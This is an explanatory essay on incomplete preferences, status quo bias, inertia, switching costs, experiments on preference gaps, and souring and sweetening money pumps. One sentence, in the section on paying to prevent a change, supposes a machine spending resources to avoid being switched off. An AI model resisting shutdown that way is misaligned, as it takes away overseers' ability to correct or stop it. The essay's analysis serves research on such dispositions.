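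A more flexible rule gives losses more weight than gains. Suppose the agent adds up its gains in pay and free time and subtracts five times its losses. Moving from A- to B+ gains 5 in free time and loses 1 in pay, so the net benefit is zero and the agent stays. Every other change of type has a negative net benefit. Moving from B to the job that scores 3 and 5 involves no loss, so the agent accepts. This rule again matches all twenty decisions. It is equivalent to counting gains and losses equally, then subtracting a penalty for moving of four times the loss.

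Economists often explain status quo bias by loss aversion, which means counting losses more heavily than gains. But loss aversion can also make an agent less inclined to choose what it already has, as Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) show in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*. They use a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model in which losses count double and each extra dollar gained matters a little less than the one before. An agent with nothing prefers a mug and $100 to $103 without a mug, because after the first $100 another $3 adds little. Once the agent has the mug and $100, though, it measures gains from there. A gain of $3 is now worth about 2.4, while losing the mug counts as a loss of 2, so the agent trades the mug for $3. The simple rule for jobs avoids this result because it values every unit of gain equally.

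If we can set a separate penalty for moving between each pair of options, we can match any transitive incomplete preferences over a finite set of options. We start with any utility function that respects all the agent's preferences, such as one of Aumann's. We then set no penalty for moves to an option the agent prefers, and for every other move we set a penalty at least as large as the utility the agent would gain.

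Two theorems show how close the connection is. Guney and Richter's 2022 paper considers which options an agent would keep if it had them, given the cost of switching to anything else on the menu. Their theorem for options without randomization relies on two conditions. First, if the agent would keep an option on one menu, it would also keep it after some of the alternatives are removed. Second, if it would keep an option on each of two menus, it would also keep it when the menus are combined.

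*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) restates Schwartz's 1976 theorem about agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent may choose any option unless it prefers something else on the menu to it. An agent chooses this way and has preferences without cycles exactly when its choices meet the same two conditions and it always chooses something. So for finite menus of plain options, the sets of options that agents with switching costs would keep are the same as the sets that agents with incomplete, cycle-free preferences may choose.

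However, "no cycles" is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent with switching costs might leave z for y and y for x but refuse to go straight from z to x, because the switching cost for that move is too high. The jobs agent never does this. To describe only agents like it, we would need to restrict the switching costs so that whenever two moves in a row are worthwhile, the direct move is too.

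The costs also leave the utilities partly undetermined. Guney and Richter point out that if an agent keeps either of two options whenever it has it, an observer can't tell which is worth more. If utility is three times pay plus free time, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, so the cost of leaving B for A must be at least 6. If utility is pay plus three times free time, A is worth 6 and B is worth 12, so the cost of leaving A for B must be at least 6. Both versions predict the same refusals, so claiming that the agent "really" values A more, or B more, doesn't help explain what it does when it already has a job. To find out which it values more, an observer would need to see it choose when it has no status quo.

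### A separate utility function for each status quo

We could go further and let the whole utility function change with the status quo. We can then fit any set of decisions about whether to stay or leave. For each status quo, we give every job the agent would accept a higher utility than its current job, and every job it would refuse a lower utility.

If an agent considers one offer at a time, a separate utility function for each status quo can fit any pattern of choices, even trading in circles. Suppose the agent leaves A+ for B, B for A, and A for A+. Its utility function favours B when it has A+, A when it has B, and A+ when it has A. An agent with a single utility function and a cost for each pair of options could never do this, as long as no cost is negative, because every trade would have to raise its utility and it couldn't end up where it started.

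Larger menus provide a stronger test. The economists Apesteguia and Ballester study when a "book" of preference relations can explain choices that depend on a reference point. Choices from several menus with the same reference point must be consistent with each other, even if choices with different reference points are not. They regard this consistency as a minimal condition of rationality.

### Several offers at once

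Incomplete preferences can fail even this minimal test. *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018) gives a full rule for an agent with incomplete preferences and inertia. If the agent prefers nothing on the menu to the status quo, it keeps the status quo. Otherwise it may choose any option it prefers to the status quo, provided it prefers nothing else on the menu to that option.

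The graduate whose status quo is unemployment likes all five jobs better than being unemployed. If employers offer her A and B, the rule permits either. If they offer her A, A+ and B, it permits A+ or B but not A. If she sometimes takes each of the permitted jobs, no utility function can explain her choices, even one that applies only to unemployed graduates. As in the earlier proof, the function would have to give all three jobs the same utility, and then she would sometimes take A from the larger menu too.

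The graduate's choices violate a consistency condition that economists call the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. It requires that if any of the options an agent would choose from a larger menu are also on a smaller one, the agent would choose exactly those from the smaller menu. The graduate would choose A+ or B from the larger menu. Of these, only B is on the smaller menu, so the axiom requires her to choose B, but she might choose A.

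Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok developed a theory in which the status quo matters but this axiom still holds among menus with the same status quo. They introduced the theory in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), and in the 2013 paper they gave a simpler set of axioms that is equivalent when there are finitely many options. Two further axioms describe how the status quo matters:

- **Status quo bias.** If an agent would leave x for y, it strictly prefers y when neither is the status quo. And if it would choose y from some menu when x is the status quo, it would choose only y from that menu when y itself is the status quo.
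- **Status quo irrelevance.** A status quo so bad that it never wins outright against other options on the menu doesn't affect the choice among them, provided something on the menu is strictly better than it.

As an example of an irrelevant status quo, Masatlioglu and Ok imagine someone who must accept a job in Boston, accept one in San Diego, or become homeless. Even if homelessness is the default, it shouldn't affect which job the person takes. They admit that the axiom is less convincing in other cases. If the status quo were a job in New York that the person was sure to leave, it might still make another big East Coast city look more or less attractive.

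An agent's choices satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a list of criteria, each giving every option a score, such that:

- with no status quo, the agent chooses the option with the highest total score;
- with a status quo, it first rules out every option that scores lower than the status quo on any criterion, and then chooses the one with the highest total from what remains.

The axioms lead to incomplete preferences and criteria without mentioning either. Each status quo has a set of options that the agent would be willing to leave it for. The status quo bias axiom, together with the others, implies that if y is in the set for x, and z is in the set for y, then z is in the set for x. The sets therefore give a transitive partial ranking. Any such ranking of finitely many options is what a group of complete rankings all agree on, and each of these complete rankings can serve as a criterion.

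For the jobs agent, let the two criteria be free time and three times the pay score. The totals are 14 for A+, 10 for A, 8 for B+, 6 for A- and 4 for B. Tripling the pay score doesn't change which jobs beat which on both criteria, so the agent makes the same four moves and refuses the other sixteen. The totals also determine which job it takes when several beat the status quo. An unemployed graduate who followed this rule would take A if offered A and B, and A+ if offered all three.

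### When there is no status quo

With no status quo, the agent Masatlioglu and Ok describe is an ordinary utility maximizer with complete preferences. In the jobs example, it ranks A+ first, then A, B+, A- and B. It chooses A+ over B when it has neither, but turns A+ down if it already has B.

This agent uses its incomplete ranking only to decide which options it would leave the status quo for, and uses its complete ranking for every other choice. The jobs agent has only the incomplete ranking, so it has no preference between A+ and B whether or not it already has one of them. The two agents make the same decisions about all twenty moves, but when there is no status quo, only the jobs agent lacks a preference between some options.

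Without a status quo, an agent with real gaps in its preferences needs some other way to choose. In one version of Gerasimou's model, an agent that can't rank any of the options may take any of them, and in another it chooses nothing. Gerasimou gives the example of a consumer who can't decide between two insurance policies and stays uninsured. She keeps her status quo, but not necessarily because she favours it. Favouring the status quo is a more natural explanation for someone who already has one of the policies, compares it with the other and keeps it.

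Ortoleva's theory of choice under uncertainty also combines a complete ranking with an incomplete test for leaving the status quo. It begins with a complete ranking for each possible status quo and another for when there is none. The axioms yield a set of probability distributions, and the agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good under all of them and better under some. If the ranking without a status quo also satisfies independence, a single distribution from inside the set determines that ranking.

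In the oil example, the set might run from 0.3 to 0.6, with 0.45 as the single probability. If this agent is offered a ticket or 40 cents and neither is the status quo, it takes the ticket, which it values at 45 cents. If it already has the 40 cents, it keeps the money, because at a probability of 0.3 the ticket is worth only 30 cents. Bewley's agent would also keep the money, but it would have no preference between the ticket and 40 cents when neither is the status quo.

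Ortoleva also considers an agent that is cautious even without a status quo. In a free choice, it values each option by its worst case within a smaller set of probabilities, say 0.4 to 0.5. It therefore takes the ticket over 35 cents, but if it already had the 35 cents, it would keep them. Adding a status quo makes this agent act as if it were less sure of the odds, although it has learned nothing about oil.

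Ortoleva concludes that status quo bias implies an underlying incomplete preference, and offers this as a justification for Bewley's model. But the argument shows only that an agent with the right pattern of status quo bias decides whether to leave the status quo as if it had incomplete preferences. The same theory gives the agent a complete ranking for choices without a status quo, so it can't show that the agent's preferences are incomplete there too.

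### Can any behaviour count as maximizing utility?

A utility function that changes freely with the status quo is one case of a more general trick. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For instance, we can treat an agent's entire life as a single outcome, and give the life it actually leads a utility of 1 and every other possible life a utility of 0. The agent then maximizes utility no matter what it does. So it seems pointless to ask whether the jobs agent is a utility maximizer, because the answer is always yes.

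The usual reply is that we have to decide what the preferences are about before we ask whether the agent maximizes a utility function. The jobs agent does not maximize any utility function over jobs alone, as the comparison of A, A+ and B showed, but it does maximize one over jobs together with starting points. These answers are compatible because they concern different objects of preference. The triviality comes from changing what the preferences are about whenever the agent's behaviour fails to fit.

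An example from Gerasimou shows that whether choices violate the Weak Axiom can depend on how we describe the options. Eve prefers w to x and to y, and she can't compare w with z. She takes an option only if she prefers it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise takes nothing. So she takes w from a menu of w, x and y, but takes nothing from a menu of w and z. If we count taking nothing as an ordinary option on both menus, she chooses w over nothing from the first and nothing over w from the second, which violates the Weak Axiom even though she has followed her incomplete preferences consistently.

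We could remove the violation by treating "nothing, when z was available" and "nothing, when x and y were available" as different options. But if we did this for every option on every menu, no option would appear on two menus, and no choice could violate the axiom. Gerasimou instead leaves "nothing" off the menu and allows Eve's choice to be empty. The consistency conditions then apply only when she chooses something.

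Describing outcomes more finely is sometimes right. Guney and Richter mention the expense and social difficulties of moving to another state for a job, and the penalties for ending a contract early. If someone refuses a better job because the move would cost $10,000, they are turning down "the new job, minus $10,000", which is a different outcome from "the new job". Their refusal doesn't show a gap or a fondness for the status quo. We can check this explanation by looking at the bills, or by seeing whether they take the job when the employer pays for the move. The jobs agent faces no such expense. If we subtract 4 from the utility of changing type just because the agent refuses to change type, we have only redescribed the refusal.

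We can roughly judge how much each description explains by counting the numbers it needs. For five jobs, one utility per job and a constant bonus take six numbers, and a separate bonus for each job brings the total to ten. Using a penalty for each move instead takes 25 numbers, more than the twenty decisions to be explained, and so does a separate utility function for each status quo. Incomplete preferences with inertia need only ten numbers, the pay and free time for each job, and they get all twenty decisions right. They also let us predict what the agent will do about a sixth job once we know its pay and free time. With a separate penalty for each move, we would have to add ten more penalties before we could predict any move to or from the new job.

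The rule that counts losses five times does better than a long list of costs because it needs only the ten scores and one weight. It also predicts choices about new jobs, and some of these predictions differ from what the jobs agent would choose. Suppose each agent has B, which scores 0 for pay and 4 for free time, and is offered a job that scores 10 for pay and 3 for free time. The loss-averse agent accepts, since the gain of 10 in pay outweighs the loss of 1 in free time counted five times. The jobs agent refuses, and would still refuse if the pay score were 100.

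## Which observations would tell the two agents apart?

An observer could quickly learn whether an agent was merely loss-averse by offering it the job with a pay score of 10. To tell other agents apart, the observer can change the default, improve the alternative, take the default away, or let somebody else threaten what the agent has.

Comparing three agents shows what each test reveals. The jobs agent has preferential gaps and keeps the default unless it prefers something else. The attached agent is a utility maximizer that values a job at its pay plus its free time, and adds 1 for the job it currently has. The reluctant agent values jobs the same way, but instead of adding 1 for its current job, it subtracts 1 from any option that requires it to act. In an ordinary trade, the attached and reluctant agents always make the same choice, because an agent keeps its current job by doing nothing.

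### Changing the default

Suppose we give an agent job A and offer to swap it for job B, then start again with B and offer A. All three agents refuse both times. The jobs agent refuses because it has no preference between the two jobs. The attached and reluctant agents refuse because each job totals 4 and they only accept an offer worth more than 5. An agent that goes by free time whenever the scores disagree would end up with B both times, and an agent that picks at random would sometimes switch. The test therefore shows whether the default affects an agent's choice, but not why it does.

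A default can also matter because of what people infer from it. Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, discuss studies of American pension plans in which changing the default greatly changed what employees chose. An employee who knows little about pensions might reasonably guess that most people pick the default, and so pick it too. That employee may have no gap in their preferences and no preference for the status quo. An experimenter can rule this out by setting the default at random and telling people so. Gilboa and Wang offer a weaker check for use outside the laboratory. If news of some kind leads a person to abandon the status quo, more news of the same kind should never bring them back to it. For example, someone who emigrates after a series of hate crimes should also have emigrated if there had been twice as many.

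### Improving the alternative

Suppose the agent has A, which scores 3 for pay and 1 for free time. We offer B and raise its free time one point at a time. The attached and reluctant agents switch when B's free time reaches 6. An agent that counts losses five times switches at 17, when the gain of 16 in free time outweighs the loss of 3 in pay, which counts as 15. The jobs agent never switches while B's pay stays at 0. If we raise B's pay instead, the jobs agent switches at 4, because B then beats A on both pay and free time. An agent with globally incomplete preferences would refuse every version of B.

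A large enough bonus or weight on losses could explain any number of refused improvements. We learn more by offering a tiny improvement to the agent's own job. If we offer a version of A that scores 0.1 higher on both pay and free time, the jobs agent takes it, and so does the agent that counts losses five times. The attached and reluctant agents turn it down, because a gain of 0.2 doesn't make up for 1. So if an agent accepts tiny improvements like this but refuses large one-sided ones, we can rule out a fixed bonus, but not yet strong loss aversion or a separate penalty for each move.

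Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use the same procedure to measure the range of sure amounts that an agent neither prefers to a gamble nor ranks below it. For Bewley's agent and the oil ticket, the range is 30 cents wide. In Karni and Vierø's model of an investor, a wider range goes with more inertia when prices change and makes the investor's holdings harder to predict. The width alone doesn't prove a gap, since a bonus for holding the ticket can produce the same range.

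### Removing the default

We can remove the default by making an agent choose between A+ and B when it has neither and can't decline both. The attached agent has no current job to favour. The reluctant agent has to act whichever job it takes, so its reluctance doesn't affect the choice. Both take A+ every time, since it totals 6 and B totals 4. The agent that Masatlioglu and Ok describe also takes A+ every time.

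The jobs agent's choices would vary if it tossed a coin, but if it used a tie-breaker they would look as consistent as any other agent's. Random choice between A+ and B is therefore evidence of a gap, but consistent choice is harder to interpret.

Even random choice might only mean that an agent is indifferent. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) presents a model that, as Gerasimou notes, allows for both indifference and incomparability and lets an observer distinguish them by the agent's behaviour. The method depends on how the two options compare with third options. Karni and Vierø show that an equivalent definition can be used, under which an agent is indifferent between two options when exactly the same things are better than each of them. If the agent has no preference between them, but something is better than only one of them, it can't compare them.

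An observer could tell the two agents apart by offering each a choice between A+ and A, and another between A+ and B. The jobs agent would take A+ over A every time but would sometimes take B over A+. Without a default, the attached agent is indifferent between A and B, and it would take A+ over either.

People's choices are hard to interpret because people also make mistakes, and some like to randomize. Either can lead someone to answer the same risky choice differently when asked again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often treat such variation as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences.

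### Paying to prevent a change

In the tests so far, it has made no difference whether a utility maximizer gives a bonus to its current job or attaches a cost to acting, but it matters when somebody else is about to change that job.

Suppose the agent has A, and its employer is about to move it to B. The agent can stop the move by paying a fee that takes 0.2 off its pay score. If it pays, it keeps A, with scores of 2.8 for pay and 1 for free time. If it does nothing, it gets B, which scores 0 for pay and 4 for free time.

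- The attached agent values A after the fee at 3.8, plus 1 because A is its current job, for a total of 4.8. B is worth 4, so it pays. It would pay any fee below 1.
- The reluctant agent also values A after the fee at 3.8, but subtracts 1 for having to act, which leaves 2.8. B is worth 4, so it lets the move happen.
- The jobs agent's default is now B. A after the fee has more pay than B but less free time, so the agent doesn't prefer it. It lets the move happen, and would do so even if stopping it were free.

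An ordinary maximizer that likes A more than B would also pay to keep A. To tell it from the attached agent, we can repeat the test with the jobs swapped, so that the agent has B and the employer is about to move it to A. The attached agent pays again, this time to keep B, while the ordinary maximizer welcomes the move.

"Prefers the status quo" therefore describes at least two different agents, which behave the same way in ordinary trades. Only one of them spends resources to keep things as they are. If both were machines that somebody was about to switch off, only that one would spend resources to stay on.

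The reluctant agent and the jobs agent both let B happen, but for different reasons, and we can tell them apart by changing what the employer has in mind. One possible replacement is slightly worse than A on both pay and free time, scoring 2.7 and 0.9. Another has no pay and only a little more free time than A, scoring 0 and 1.5.

| The employer is about to replace A with | Attached agent | Reluctant agent | Jobs agent |
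|---|---|---|---|
| B (0 and 4) | Pays | Lets it happen | Lets it happen |
| A slightly worse job (2.7 and 0.9) | Pays | Lets it happen | Pays |
| A job without pay (0 and 1.5) | Pays | Pays | Lets it happen |

The jobs agent pays to avoid the slightly worse job because A is better on both counts even after the fee. The reluctant agent doesn't, because paying would spare it a loss of only 0.2, less than the penalty of 1 for acting. The reluctant agent does pay to avoid the unpaid job, because it would lose more than 2 by doing nothing. The jobs agent doesn't, because the unpaid job offers a little more free time, which is enough to leave it without a preference.

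An agent with gaps in its preferences could also apply inertia to its current state, like the worker who files a form to keep job A. But if filing the form carries a fee, this rule doesn't determine the agent's choice, because its options are B and A with less pay, and neither is the job it has now. We would need to know whether it still counts A as the same job after the fee. An agent that files a free form but won't pay even a small fee is following a rule about staying put rather than attaching a value to staying.

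Paying to keep A needn't be a mistake. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational, and discusses the view that we have reason to favour valuable things that already exist. On that view, someone may have a real reason to pay to keep an old building rather than replace it with an equally good new one. The attached agent would be rational in such cases, and the test would still separate it from the other two.

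Ritov and Baron's subjects preferred inaction even when it brought change, so they were closer to the reluctant agent than to the attached one. But people can do nothing either because they dislike acting or because they have a gap in their preferences, so experiments on incomplete preferences have needed other methods.

### Experiments on people

Most of these experiments let people avoid choosing, then try to rule out every reason for doing so other than a gap in their preferences. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone. Subjects faced choices between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes, and could either commit in the first session or wait until a second session a week later. Committing early earned a small extra gain. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains that this was meant to exclude indifference, because an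 indifferent person would take the extra money. Enough subjects postponed anyway for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete. The degree of indecision was also stable across lotteries of different riskiness.

Another possible explanation for postponing is that people expect to know their own tastes better in a week and pay to keep their options open until then. Danan treats this as part of what indecision means. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the results reveal incompleteness only if we assume this link between indecision and a taste for flexibility.

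In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used real goods, showing students all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths, such as a better-known brand or a wireless connection. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end. One subject in four won a headset, and winners who had deferred on the menu that determined their prize lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

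The analysis covered 282 people, 128 of whom had to choose. Of the 154 who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half the menus. Among the choices they made, 71% of the group that could defer never contradicted an earlier choice, compared with 57% of the group that had to choose. For about four in five of those who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences fitted their behaviour better than utility maximization did. In that model, people choose by the same rule as Gerasimou's Eve. One subject, for example, picked headset v over w and y, and z over w and y, but deferred when both v and z were on the menu.

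In the first experiment, subjects could try the headsets before their final choice, so those who deferred may have wanted to learn more about them. The second experiment removed that opportunity, and people deferred about as often. A bigger worry is that 58 subjects in the first experiment deferred on at least one menu with a single headset, where there was nothing to decide. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these subjects, but report that the main results hold with them included. Their deferrals still suggest that people sometimes put off a choice for reasons unrelated to comparing the options.

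Cettolin and Riedl gave people a coin toss instead of a delay. Subjects chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if the ball drawn was their colour. Over 21 choices, the mixture in one urn was known and changed in steps of five balls, while the mixture in the other was unknown and stayed the same. Subjects could also say they were indifferent and let chance pick the urn. Someone who acts on a single probability for the unknown urn should let chance pick at most once, when the two urns are equally attractive. Someone whose probability ranges from 0.33 to 0.47 might do so three times, when the known urn gives a 35%, 40% or 45% chance.

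Cettolin and Riedl began with 55 subjects and removed 20 who had made plainly inferior choices. Of the remaining 35, 48% used the coin toss more than once. In a second experiment, they replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, and 90% of the 40 subjects in the analysis used the coin toss at most once. Careless answers would have produced repeated use in both experiments. In a third experiment, they raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. A person with the same range of probabilities should then hesitate at higher odds of winning from the known urn, and the 38 subjects in the analysis did tend to use the coin toss at higher odds than before.

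Some people might choose a coin toss because they like randomizing. Cettolin and Riedl added a test for this in their 2019 article. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, it measured whether people would pay a small amount for the coin toss. Someone who likes randomizing has a reason to pay, but someone who just can't rank the urns doesn't. Of the subjects who had used the coin toss repeatedly, about half behaved as Bewley's model of incomplete preferences predicts, a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. If half of all subjects use the coin toss repeatedly, only about a quarter of all subjects clearly fit Bewley's model.

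In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked people directly whether they were undecided, rather than inferring it from some other act. Their 639 online participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that they didn't know. To encourage careful answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used them to estimate each person's preferences, then based payments on what the estimate implied about a choice the person had never faced. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate.

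"Don't know" answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons, though 39% of participants gave at least one. People seemed to understand the difference between indecision and indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also reported indifference mostly between similar gambles and indecision mostly between dissimilar ones, as we would expect if gaps in preferences come from trade-offs.

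The participants also faced the same comparisons without the last two answers. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated, and 95% of them did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people don't know they have, which would bring the share with incomplete preferences to 98%. The 98% figure is weak evidence, because someone who makes a mistake in 14% of choices will almost certainly make at least one in more than forty. Better evidence is that reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know, with a correlation of about 0.8 across questions. Even this might partly reflect close calls, which produce both hesitation and error.

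Estimates of how common preference gaps are depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite experiments from the 1980s in which about 10% of subjects were undecided, and one from 2015 in which 87% were unsure at least once. In the earlier experiments, the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know". In the later one, people could say they were unsure and still name the point at which they would switch, so they could admit doubt without giving up the choice.

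The experiments also give conflicting evidence about where gaps in preferences come from. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects hardly ever used the coin toss repeatedly when they knew all the odds, which suggests that the gaps come from uncertain beliefs. But when Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the odds, 37% still said "don't know" at least once, almost the same share as among earlier participants, which suggests uncertain tastes. The two results may be compatible. Cettolin and Riedl varied the choices in steps of five percentage points and counted only people who avoided choosing at least twice, so they could have missed narrow gaps in taste.

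Researchers have recently looked for stricter ways to rule out complete preferences. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a mechanism that limits which choices are consistent with very broad models of complete preferences, including models in which people randomize to hedge their bets. When subjects' choices departed from ordinary expected utility, they often fell outside those limits too. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment without risk in which people could select several options from a menu. Models with stable preferences that allow for indifference, incompleteness or both explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well, and most of those subjects showed some real indifference.

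None of these experiments tests whether subjects would pay to keep what they already have when threatened with losing it. They give good evidence that some people have gaps in their preferences, at least in some choices, but much weaker evidence about whether those people would defend their current state, accept the default, or just avoid the trouble of acting.

### Changing preferences or incomplete ones?

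Economists have mostly explained attachment to the status quo without assuming that preferences are incomplete. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) writes that behavioural economists usually let a person's preferences change with what the person owns, as if the person were a different agent with each set of possessions. Mandler objects that many properties of preferences then become impossible to test. A model with a separate utility function for each status quo has this problem, since it can fit even an agent that trades in circles.

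Mandler also objects that if preferences change with possessions, we can't say whether a person's decisions make them better or worse off. A worker who leaves job A for job B may be worse off by the preferences she had in A and better off by the preferences she has in B. Mandler instead explains the same attachment with incomplete preferences that don't change. The worker is then neither better nor worse off with B, but she would be worse off with A- than with A, whichever job she started from. This is an advantage if her preferences are stable, but it doesn't show that they are. People's tastes may well change once they have lived with something for a while.

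Loss aversion is the best-known account of the kind Mandler criticizes. Gal argues in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that we don't need it. In the classic findings, such as people demanding more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy one, the choice between a loss and a gain is also a choice between the status quo and change. A general tendency to stay put would therefore explain the findings just as well. Gal derives that tendency from the assumptions that people need a motive to act and that their preferences are often vague. This is close to Bewley's inertia, but it is based on psychology rather than axioms.

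The explanations can also be combined, so finding that someone weighs losses heavily doesn't show that their preferences are complete. *Reference-dependent utility with shifting reference points and incomplete preferences* (2007) develops a theory in which people judge options by comparing them with a reference point, which is itself one of the options and changes from one decision to the next. Bleichrodt (2009), in *Reference-dependent expected utility with incomplete preferences*, extends the approach to choices under uncertainty.

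The paid-protection test could help here, but only if we know what a loss-averse person counts as a loss, because the same degree of loss aversion can lead someone either to pay to keep their current job or to accept the move. Suppose the agent that counts losses five times measures from its current job, A. Moving to B gains 3 in free time and loses 3 in pay, for a net value of -12, while paying the fee to stay has a net value of -1. The agent pays, and would give up almost 2.4 points of pay to keep A. Now suppose it measures from B because B is what will happen if it does nothing. Stopping the move then gains 2.8 in pay after the fee and loses 3 in free time, for a net value of -12.2, so the agent doesn't pay.

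## Can preferential gaps be exploited, and does keeping the default protect the agent?

An agent with no preference between two jobs might agree to swap one for the other, then agree to a second swap, and finish with a job it likes less than the one it started with. A series of trades like this is called a money pump because whoever arranges the trades could collect a little money each time. Inertia, which means never trading without a preference, stops the best-known pump because the agent never makes the first swap, but it also makes the agent miss improvements.

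### Two series of offers

Both series start with an agent in job A that knows in advance which offers will come. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) credits the souring pump to Ruth Chang. In this pump, the agent first chooses between keeping A and trading it for B. If it keeps A, the offers end. If it takes B, it can then keep B or trade it for A-. For example, a worker might leave job A for job B, and her old employer might then offer her A back with less pay and less free time, which is A-.

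The sweetening pump begins with the same choice between A and B, but an agent that takes B can then trade it for A+. For example, a firm might fill its A+ jobs only with people who already do B.

The jobs agent has a gap between B and each of the A jobs, so its preferences permit it to accept or refuse each offer. It can still go wrong over the series, by trading twice in the souring pump or by keeping A in the sweetening pump.

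This section compares four agents, three of which have the same preferences. The jobs agent follows inertia. The random agent tosses a coin whenever it meets a gap. The planner compares whole plans at the start, discards any plan whose final job it likes less than the final job of another plan, picks one of the rest and keeps to it. The fourth, the attached agent, is the utility maximizer with a bonus of 1 for its current job.

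| Agent | Ends the souring pump with | Ends the sweetening pump with |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | A (half the time), B (a quarter) or A- (a quarter) | A (half the time), B (a quarter) or A+ (a quarter) |
| Jobs agent | A | A |
| Attached agent | A | A, or A+ if it looks ahead |
| Planner | A or B | B or A+ |

Inertia protects the jobs agent in the souring pump, where nothing on offer is better than A. In the sweetening pump, it ends up with A when it could have had A+, which it prefers. Thornley makes this objection to inertia in a note to *There are no coherence theorems*. Even if someone moved the jobs agent to B for free, it would then refuse A+.

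*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In these two pumps, the jobs agent meets the first standard but not the second.

The souring pump works only on gaps. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to any worsened version of A, so it would never take A- in exchange for B. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses this to distinguish indifference from incompleteness. Trading between options an agent is indifferent about never leads it to an inferior outcome, while trading across gaps can. Mandler finds that indifference and incompleteness lead to the same behaviour in one-shot choices.

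### When is a refusal a loss?

If the attached agent considers only the first offer in the sweetening pump, it refuses, because A is worth 5 to it and B only 4. If it looks ahead, it sees that it would later swap B (then worth 5) for A+ (worth 6). Since A+ is also worth more than A, it accepts both trades.

With a bonus of 3 instead of 1, the attached agent keeps A however far ahead it looks, because A is then worth 7 and A+ is still worth 6. The agent loses nothing by its own utility, and it would turn down A+ even in a direct swap for A. The jobs agent would accept that swap, so failing to reach A+ is a loss by its own preferences.

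The jobs agent is harder to distinguish from the maximizer that subtracts 4 for each change of job type, because the two agree about every individual move, including the direct swap of A for A+. The maximizer also keeps A in the sweetening pump. Reaching A+ through B would take two changes of type, so it would be worth 6 - 8 = -2, compared with 4 for staying. The two agents therefore make the same choices throughout, but only the jobs agent misses an improvement, since the maximizer does better by keeping A.

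If every change of type means moving house, A+ after two moves is worse than A+ alone, and turning it down is sensible. If the agent cares only about which job it ends up with, turning it down is a mistake. An observer can tell the two agents apart by offering both trades as a single package, a brief spell in B followed by A+, which the agent must accept or refuse as a whole. The agent that cares only about the final job accepts because the package ends in a job it prefers, while the agent that has to move house refuses because the package still contains two moves.

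### Staying put as a veto

John Wentworth defended inertia in a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, the essay began with a puzzle about financial markets. In general, markets don't act as if they maximized a utility function, though one might expect them to because they are very hard to exploit. Wentworth attributed this to path dependence. Trading changes who is rich, which affects the trades the market will make next, even at the same prices.

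Wentworth's simpler example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so there is a gap between them. Wentworth read every such gap as a disposition to stay put. He argued that any system with gaps but no cycles behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. He took this to show that such a system needn't waste anything, since it never pays to end up back where it started.

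The sweetening pump shows the weakness in that defence. Suppose the jobs agent is a committee of two, one member caring about pay and the other about free time. The pay member vetoes the move from A to B because pay would fall from 3 to 0. If the committee already had B, the free-time member would veto the move to A+ because free time would fall from 4 to 2. Together, the two moves would raise pay from 3 to 4 and free time from 1 to 2, so the vetoes leave both members worse off than if they had allowed both moves. By 2023 Wentworth had withdrawn his claim that incomplete preferences need not lead to a dominated strategy, and he and Lorell argued that the members would do better to sign a contract limiting their vetoes.

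Inertia also produces choices that look inconsistent. The jobs agent refuses B when it has A-, and refuses A when it has B. Anyone who took each refusal to mean "what I have is at least as good" would conclude that A- is at least as good as A, but the agent would leave A- for A. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) connects incomplete preferences with choices that are intransitive but rational, and the jobs agent seems to be an example. Its preferences are transitive, and they look cyclic only if we treat its refusals as rankings. Nobody can lead the agent around that cycle, because it only moves to a job it prefers.

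Whether inertia leaves the agent worse off depends on how the offers arrive. Mu (2021), in *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, studies an agent that goes through a list of options one by one, compares each with the one it holds, and keeps the one it holds when it can't compare them. Mu works out which patterns of choice this procedure can produce and which preferences could explain a given pattern.

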